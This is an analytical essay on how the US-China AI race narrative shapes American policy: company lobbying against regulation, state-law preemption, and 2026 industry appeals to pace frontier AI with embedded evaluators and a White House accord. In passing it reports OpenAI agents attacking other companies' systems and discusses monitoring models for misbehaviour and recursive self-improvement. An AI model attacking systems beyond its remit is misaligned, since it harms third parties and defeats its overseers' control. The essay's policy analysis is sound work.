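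Leading Chinese companies want AGI, and the Chinese state wants a strong AI industry that does not depend on America. Nobody has shown publicly that China has a state crash programme to reach superintelligence first. The United States has no such programme either, although its companies are plainly racing each other. Either country could have a secret project, but one as large as Aschenbrenner imagined would need enormous amounts of power and chips, which are hard to hide.

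American suspicion can also make it harder to learn whether China is racing. The USCC, which recommends racing China, sent a delegation there in July 2026, the first in seven years, and Kuiken complained of a cool reception. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, said that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy, and that letting technology executives speak candidly to its members would carry risks and bring little benefit. His remarks appear in 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news report that accuses the commission of hype.

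### Would silence have been better?

People worried about AI argued over the commission's proposal in a forum discussion titled *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). Some thought their own movement had helped bring it about. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that a meaningful part of Aschenbrenner's influence and thinking came from the AI safety community. A critic called the outcome a predictable result of telling people that a hugely powerful technology was near. A defender of speaking out replied that many people had kept quiet about AI's power, and that their silence had probably not helped, because the power becomes obvious as it arrives.

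Washington's record supports the defender's point that officials did not need a warning about superintelligence to see China as a rival. In March 2021, a national commission led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt urged the government to beat China in AI, and the chip controls came in 2022. Had people worried about safety said nothing, officials would still have heard about AGI from companies seeking contracts and infrastructure. This shows that silence would have failed, but not that telling the government to win was better than asking it to negotiate.

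The two texts differed more than the responses to them. *Situational Awareness* may have contributed to the commission's recommendation to race, which Congress did not adopt. *AI 2027* reached Vice President Vance, who worried about the danger, but it led to no known change in policy. Two months after his interview, the administration published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. The comparison is a weak test of framing. Congress had created the commission to study the risks of trade with China, so its members were likely to favour competition whatever they read, and the evidence for the response to *AI 2027* is one reader's answer to one question.

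Vance's answer still suggests why a warning about the race itself did not make restraint look possible. He had to explain what America would do if China carried on, and *AI 2027* gave him little help with that. In its story, Chinese spies steal the model, and the main argument against stopping is that China is only two months behind. A reader can accept the whole warning and come away more worried about China.

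## The race with China as an argument against regulation

When Vance wondered what America would do if China carried on, technology companies had already been asking Congress the same question for seven years, usually when it was considering regulating them. Citing the race to argue against regulation is the best-documented form of amplification, because companies make their requests in writing or at public hearings. Anyone can compare what they asked for with the threat they described and with what they got.

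### The commission and its chairman

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a security conference that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. The speech appears in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies. China had not caught up by 2020, and its best models of 2025 were at most level with American ones, but the gap did shrink, as Schmidt expected.

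Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, and Schmidt became its chairman. Its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested directly in several AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, and that venture funds he backed had made dozens more AI investments. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule. The commission tried to work in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued for access to its records and meetings and won.

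In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that America was not ready to compete with China. According to Transformer, the commissioners asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer Pentagon ties with AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. They got much of what they asked for. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, more than double but well short of fivefold. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Jason Matheny, a former commissioner, was among the officials involved.

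Schmidt stood to gain from much of this, but not from another of the commission's recommendations, that the United States declare that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. So a report about beating China also proposed a joint restraint. President Biden and President Xi affirmed that principle in November 2024, though the commission may have had little to do with that. The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, however.

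When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its executive director moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a new, privately funded body with the same aims. It argued that America should prefer "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI.

### Antitrust, privacy and public money

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) follows the argument through three areas of policy. Its first example in antitrust is Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing in Congress, which a news photographer captured. They included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone proposed splitting up Facebook. The next year Sheryl Sandberg, Zuckerberg's deputy, said that people also worried about big Chinese companies and that nobody was going to break those up.

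In September 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper describing several House antitrust bills as risks to national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making a similar case. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

Chinese regulators had meanwhile cracked down on their own technology companies, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. None of the American bills became law, but it is hard to say how much the argument about China contributed to their failure, because companies had also told legislators that the bills would ruin popular services. President Biden explicitly rejected the argument about China in his competition order of July 2021, and his officials continued to sue large technology companies.

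Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that strict privacy rules on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, Facebook had been trying to enter the Chinese market. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce used the same argument against a federal privacy bill, although China had passed a national privacy law in 2021 and the United States still had none. The Chinese law does little to restrain the Chinese state. The American bill failed largely because Californian Democrats feared it would override their state's stronger protections.

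The argument was most successful when people used it to ask for public money. Schmidt's commission had warned that a few large companies dominated AI and that start-ups were finding it harder to grow. One remedy was a national research resource to give academics computing power, but AI Now pointed out that the government would probably rent that power from the same few companies. AI Now also found it odd that people who contrasted American free enterprise with Chinese central planning would respond to China with an industrial policy.

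AI Now's evidence is mostly quotations. They show that companies used the argument often and for different purposes, but not that it changed any votes.

### What OpenAI asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for a national AI plan, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, has published 10,068 of the responses. In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI (2025) wrote that as America approached AGI, the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, and OpenAI brought China into every policy proposal.

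OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Companies that joined would tell officials about risks and capabilities, and would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI argued that states can enforce such rules more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. This is true, especially when a Chinese company releases its model for anyone to download. But OpenAI didn't estimate how much the rules would slow it down. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures, though most state bills never pass. The only example it named was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. Before the veto, opponents funded by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

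OpenAI also wanted the government to protect its use of copyrighted material under fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It claimed that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". But without fair use, American companies could often still get the data by paying for it. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, and it remained one of the leading companies. The settlement is only a rough guide to what a general duty to pay would cost, because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

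Google's submission made largely the same points, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025). The White House published its plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Its first sentence is "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". President Trump signed three executive orders the same day, according to the National Law Review. Two of them, on data centre permits and AI exports, matched what OpenAI had wanted.

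| What OpenAI requested | What happened |
|---|---|
| Exemption from state rules on frontier models | Congress has not granted it |
| Protection for training on copyrighted work | No new law; the courts are deciding |
| Faster permits for data centres | Granted by executive order, July 2025 |
| No limits on how many chips friendly countries can buy | Granted in May 2025, when the government withdrew the whole rule |
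| Faster government purchasing of AI | Adopted as policy in the July 2025 plan |
| Continued strict controls on chips for China | Loosened in 2025 |

The last row is surprising, because of all these requests it was the one that bore most directly on China's ability to catch up.

OpenAI did well on requests the president could grant alone, but badly on those that needed Congress. Trump was also easy to persuade, having revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025 and promised to remove barriers to American AI. OpenAI quoted that policy at the top of its submission, and he would probably have approved more data centres anyway. State laws and copyright, however, had organised defenders, including authors, child-safety groups and state officials from both parties.

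### The fight over state laws

OpenAI conceded in a footnote that overriding state laws (pre-emption) "will require an act of Congress". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without it America would lose the AI race to China. Forty state attorneys general objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

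Republican leaders tried again that autumn to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress still didn't pass the measure. On 11 December Trump signed an order that again presents state regulation as an obstacle to winning a race (Federal Register, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*, he also promised that the national standard he wanted from Congress would respect copyright, which fell short of the firm support for fair use that OpenAI had asked for.

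The order didn't stop the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were regulating AI more and more. But in May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Colorado's governor had disliked the original law from the start, and the state had already postponed it.

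Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the dispute over state AI laws as of 29 November 2026. In March the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed stating that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC, which had once sued Schmidt's commission, replied that the agency had no such power. After a year of trying to override state laws, the administration had no statute and no court ruling in its favour.

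Legislators in both parties had begun to offer companies uniform rules if they accepted some federal ones. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish how they manage risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in those areas. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep their country "the global leader in AI",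 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He was supporting federal rules with much the same appeal to American leadership that others had used to oppose state ones.

On 19 November Trahan went further and called for the federal rules to be a floor, so that states could keep stricter ones. Companies that wanted relief from strict state rules would then gain very little. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any bill will have to survive a possible veto from a president who favours light regulation.

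### Anthropic's case for a long lead

In its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic used competition with China to argue for a different kind of restriction. The paper describes two futures. In one, America tightens its controls on chips, stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, and by 2028 it has a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, America does none of this, and Chinese companies catch up or overtake.

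Anthropic's case rests on computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Anthropic put America's lead in models at only "several months", and said the lead was that small because of smuggled chips, remotely rented chips and copying. If that is right, closing the loopholes should widen the lead a lot, but it would do much less if Chinese engineers are close mainly because they use their chips better. Anthropic replies that researchers also need computing power to discover better methods.

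Anthropic's paper also argues, as OpenAI's submission does not, that in a close race companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It therefore presents a long lead as a way to make safety rules politically possible. This fits the race models in which rivals cut more corners when they are close. It also fits what happened in January 2025, when David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited DeepSeek's new model as a reason for having scrapped Biden's order.

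In 2018 and 2019, when America's lead in AI looked much longer, Facebook's executives were already saying that regulation would help China. Opponents of regulation can argue that it would endanger America's lead whether that lead is short or long, so a lead of 24 months would not necessarily bring regulation.

Anthropic also expects talks with China on safety to go best when America is far ahead. The history of nuclear talks gives this mixed support. In 1946, when only America had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control. The two countries agreed a partial test ban in 1963, while America was still well ahead, but did not sign a treaty limiting long-range weapons until 1972, after the Soviets had caught up. A weaker rival has more reason to want limits, but also to fear that they will keep it weak.

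### Does giving up rules buy security?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. It would help only if the lead lasted, the rules had been slowing companies down substantially, and the extra speed made the country safer overall. Abiri thinks all three conditions are false.

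As evidence that leads don't last, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Those figures come from ratings on a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The rating scale has no natural zero, so a percentage gap means little. Measured in time, the American lead has been short but persistent, and a few months can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Chinese hackers might have had that head start instead.

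Abiri argues that clear rules often speed up innovation, and that environmental standards produced Tesla and BYD. Both carmakers also had generous government support. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which suggests that they cost companies little, not that the innovation they prompt covers the cost. Europe's data protection law is worse for his case, since economists who studied Google's app store estimated in 2022 that it had driven out about a third of the apps. Most of those apps came from small developers, whereas the FRONTIER Act would mainly burden a few very rich companies.

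How much a rule cuts a company's lead depends on what it delays and for how long. Suppose an American company is 26 weeks ahead of its Chinese rival and releases a new model every six months, and a law makes it wait two weeks for outside tests before each release. If it can train the next model while it waits, its lead in released models falls to 24 weeks and stays there. If each wait also holds up the next model, the delays add up, and the lead falls to 18 weeks after two years. A six-month halt that the rival ignored would eliminate the original lead. Abiri's argument works well for testing and reporting, but it doesn't show that a country could safely stop alone.

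Abiri's third objection is the strongest. A model that helps amateurs make biological weapons endangers the country that built it, whichever country is ahead. Deregulation can also shorten a country's lead. If a company guards its models poorly, a rival can steal in a day what took months to build, so a rule requiring good security could help America more than the delay it causes would hurt. Abiri also argues that the case for deregulation survives because it suits companies and politicians. That may well be true, but it doesn't affect whether the case is right.

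### The case for the companies

The competition is real, even when companies use it to argue against regulation. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic publications and found reasonable grounds for treating AI as a security matter. The same systems have civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain than missiles, and both countries' armed forces are investing heavily. The review also found many critics who thought talk of an AI cold war exaggerated China's abilities. Some of their evidence was poor. One index they cited ranked China 23rd in the world for AI readiness, although it has the second-best models. The review covered academic work up to 2024, before DeepSeek made China's progress hard to dismiss.

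Delay also has drawbacks, and some of OpenAI's complaints about it were specific. It said that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial world, with no clear evidence of better protection, and that a new power line could take ten years or more. These would be good reasons for reform even if China had no AI industry. Fifty different sets of state rules would also be a nuisance, particularly for a start-up with few lawyers.

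A claim can be true even when the person making it has a stake in the answer. During the missile gap debate, the Army and Navy had an interest in low estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and their estimates were closer to the truth than the Air Force's high ones. If interested parties had to keep quiet, legislators would hear from very few people who had trained a large model.

### Telling exploitation from concern

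Nobody can observe a company's motives, but its requests are public and can be compared with the threat it describes. A sincere request should reduce that threat and go no further than necessary. If the danger is that China will lead by 2030, that might justify a temporary exemption from a rule that causes serious delay, but not a permanent exemption from rules that cause little delay. It also counts in a company's favour if it supports measures that cost it money, keeps to its position when its commercial interests change, and would accept a rule that also bound its rivals. Facebook did badly on consistency, since it warned Congress about China soon after trying to do business there.

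OpenAI's 2025 submission does poorly on most of these tests. Its request to keep chip controls on China and its offer to help the government test Chinese models both fit the threat. The exemption it sought from state safety rules fits less well, because OpenAI gave no evidence that the rules would slow it down and proposed no time limit on the exemption. It also asked for tax credits, loans and a larger share of foreign markets, and almost nothing on the list would have burdened the company. OpenAI's position had also changed. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. DeepSeek's progress in between may have been an honest reason for the change.

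An older episode makes that explanation harder to accept. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. The 2025 submission reads like a list of things OpenAI wanted anyway, though its staff may still have been sincerely worried about China.

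Anthropic does better, because the chip controls it supports would directly slow China and it doesn't ask for relief from safety rules at home. In September 2025 it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, which an executive told the *Financial Times* would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. It also endorsed a California safety law that applies to Anthropic itself. But it would profit from its proposals too. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to American buyers, slowing China would hold back competitors that sell their models at low prices, and stopping rivals from copying Anthropic's models would protect its main product. Of its requests, the call for democracies to adopt AI faster is the least connected to the threat from China and the most like advertising.

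A plan to "lock in" an American lead, sincere or not, is likely to alarm people in Beijing. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its 2025 plan, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made a limit binding both itself and its Chinese rivals one of its main requests. OpenAI's submission doesn't raise the possibility, and Anthropic thinks talks with China would go better once America is well ahead.

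## The 2026 appeals from AI company staff and chief executives

In May 2026 Anthropic was still asking Washington to secure a long lead over China. On 4 June it also asked for a way for rivals to slow down together. Over the next six months, staff and chief executives at most of the leading American AI companies made similar appeals. Most earlier warnings about an AI race came from people outside the companies or people who had just left them. The 2026 appeals came from people still working there, who said openly that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. The companies went on training and releasing models, so we can compare the appeals with what the companies did.

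### An option to slow down

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, head of the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote the June post. As Quartz reported, they thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Their main reason was that AI was already doing much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's model Claude accounted for more than 80 per cent of contributions to the company's code, and engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. Volume of code is a poor measure of progress and people are bad at judging their own productivity, but even half that gain would be large. Clark and Favaro warned that AI might soon design its own successors without human involvement, which they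 called full recursive self-improvement.

They argued that a pause by one company would change who was ahead without giving society the time it needed, so they didn't propose that Anthropic stop. A credible slowdown would need several well-funded companies near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They expected checking to be difficult, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a company that cheated might take the lead. Companies couldn't adopt this shared restraint until someone had worked out how to verify it.

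Clark told CNN that he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. That is a little generous to Anthropic, which could stop its own training at any time but had no way to make its competitors stop. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had retreated from an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, and had blamed a regulatory climate that put national competitiveness ahead of precaution. The company had just raised $65 billion, and in the week of the post it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

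In July, 1,171 employees of several rival companies made a shorter joint appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that automation, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

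The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* soon reported more than 1,200 signatories, along with Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The appeal had support from leaders of at least two of the companies, unlike the 2018 protest by Google employees against their managers.

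John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a game-theoretic reason for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

The statement probably created some common knowledge. A researcher at OpenAI who signed it could see that Meta's chief scientist shared her worry, and could assume that he had seen her name too. But signing didn't commit anyone to slow down if the others did. A company deciding whether to trust its rivals learned that their staff wanted a way to slow down, but very little about when their managers would use it. The first twenty signatories listed also all worked at American companies. A reader in Beijing would have learned that American researchers felt under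 pressure, and could have taken that as a sign of either anxiety or rapid progress.

### Agreement within a day

By early September some signatories were asking for more than tools. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies agreed on shared safety standards. A few days later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

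On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for the companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
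3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compared the idea of trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

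Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: the speed at which AI was improving AI, and OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had attacked other companies' systems. Both were new information about danger, whereas he had known about competitive pressure for years. He didn't say that the June or July appeals had influenced him. It's quite possible that the chief executives would have called for restraint that autumn even if nobody had publicised the pressure. The earlier appeals may still have affected what they called for, since Amodei's second and third steps closely resemble what the July signatories wanted tools for.

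His case for slowing rather than stopping also fits the two-company example. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his argument that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. A company that slows slightly loses less if its rival cheats, so it needs less trust to take the risk, but it also gains less time.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. (SpaceXAI is Musk's company, formerly xAI.) Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Commentators again described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, explained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI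 wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. That describes an assurance game, since assurances would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

A company in either game has a reason to say yes. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms talks, even the most aggressive governments want to be seen as doves, and a chief executive who planned to keep racing would also have welcomed a slowdown by everyone else. None of the replies that Huamani and ABC News describe included a date or an amount for any slowdown. Altman made a more costly statement that weekend when he said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. But the company could still raise money privately, and by the end of the month it was reportedly looking for at least $30 billion.

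### Three objections

Parekh (2026) notes in passing, in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the racers but isn't one of them, so it has no rival to fear if it slows down. But it would lose a good deal of revenue if its customers slowed down, and assurances between AI companies wouldn't change that. We should therefore expect suppliers to be harder to persuade than the companies themselves.

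David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reported this as a decisive answer. Sacks was right that no law required Anthropic or OpenAI to train its next model on any particular day. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by doing it alone, as the July signatories had said. His question is more useful for identifying which of the companies' proposals they could carry out without the government. They need nobody's permission to invite evaluators in, move staff to safety work or delay a training run, and a company that had done none of these while asking Washington for help would have deserved suspicion.

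The third objection was about who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and thought Amodei believed what he wrote. But Anthropic was winning the race, and Karpf argued that every proposal would benefit it. He also observed that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf wanted public authorities such as the Federal Trade Commission to enforce rules on the industry, instead of letting the industry write them.

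A limit on how fast everyone can improve tends to keep companies in their current order, which benefits whoever is first. The 2023 pause letter drew the opposite suspicion because its terms favoured companies that were behind. Any company that proposed a slowdown would probably be suspected of a selfish motive. Karpf's remedy deals with this better than looking for purer motives would, because a public authority can set a limit that its proposer doesn't control.

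### Public assurances as evidence in court

On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions worth less. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs argued that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals publicly agreed with it.

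The suit shows a problem with using publicity to build trust. American antitrust law lets competitors slow down independently, even if each is watching the others, but it can punish an agreement to restrict output. A promise specific enough to reassure a rival, such as one to delay for six weeks if the rival does too, looks much more like an agreement than a vague statement of concern does. Companies that follow legal advice will therefore tend to make vague statements, which do least to reassure a rival deciding whether to slow down.

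The plaintiffs weren't defending a race for its own sake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs didn't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their position is close to Karpf's, but a ruling in their favour might also discourage the companies from voluntarily holding back at the same time as a rival.

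Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI needed neither an exemption nor a new law to begin. They may have been thinking of different measures. A company can admit evaluators without consulting anyone, but companies would need the kind of conversations for which Amodei wanted a waiver to agree on a joint limit on the rate of progress.

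By October the request had grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration was accusing them of protecting themselves from competition, and a broad exemption could do that. If companies may agree to release fewer models for safety reasons, outsiders will struggle to tell when the real reason is to keep prices up. A waiver would be easier to defend if it covered only safety standards and the timing of training runs, and required officials to be present and a public record to be kept.

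### New oversight

The first joint document came on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that a company training frontier models should monitor them for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

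The Accord is voluntary, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which may explain why Huang could sign it 17 days after Amodei's essay. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it only "a start" and Sacks saying the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI also launched products designed to make its AI more capable and independent. The regular meetings may be the most useful part, because rivals will need somewhere to discuss any more demanding agreement.

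Embedded evaluators are the best example of one company's public commitment changing what another did. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September, and Altman promised the same within hours. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff from the evaluator METR had much the same access as its own employees. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI may have wanted outside help anyway after its troubles over the summer, but Altman had publicly tied its decision to Anthropic's.

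Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, in which competitive pressure makes companies more careful. It should work best for practices that are easy to adopt and popular with recruits, and badly for slowing down, which requires a large sacrifice and which a rival can exploit. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so draws others into both races. Amodei concedes a large part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

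Karpf doubted that evaluators could restrain a company that had invited them in. Banks tolerate resident supervisors because the law requires it and allows heavy fines. Without legal force, he expected evaluators to act more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. He also noted that Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so a poorly paid evaluator with a desk there would sooner or later apply for one. The terms of the arrangements address some of these concerns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. But both companies entered the arrangements voluntarily, and a company under enough pressure could end them.

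The most promising fact for coordination is that METR now works inside both companies. Its staff may be able to see unreleased models at two of the strongest companies, and so detect the hidden leads that make a joint slowdown hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Whether this helps the companies trust each other depends on how much METR is allowed to tell each about the other. The right to redact was presumably meant to protect such secrets.

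On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws in its bill was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay took a stronger position on each point that had drawn attention.

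| Issue | Anthropic's bill, leaked in October | Amodei's essay of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test models | Evaluators need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| When the government may block a model | After showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | When the risk to the public is unacceptable, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |

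The criticism may have worked, but Anthropic had other reasons to change its position. Democrats had since won the House, and Lori Trahan had already called for a federal floor. An essay is also less of a commitment than a bill. Until Anthropic circulates a new text, nobody can say whether its lobbyists are asking for what its chief executive recommends. The leak at least let people compare the company's lobbying with its public statements, which they usually can't do when a company publicises a danger and lobbies in private.

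### How much Anthropic slowed down

The second essay also announced the first substantial slowdown that a company presented as an example for the others. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It planned to use the delay to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

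Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better ways to detect misuse. It promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and allowing an agency to extend the wait.

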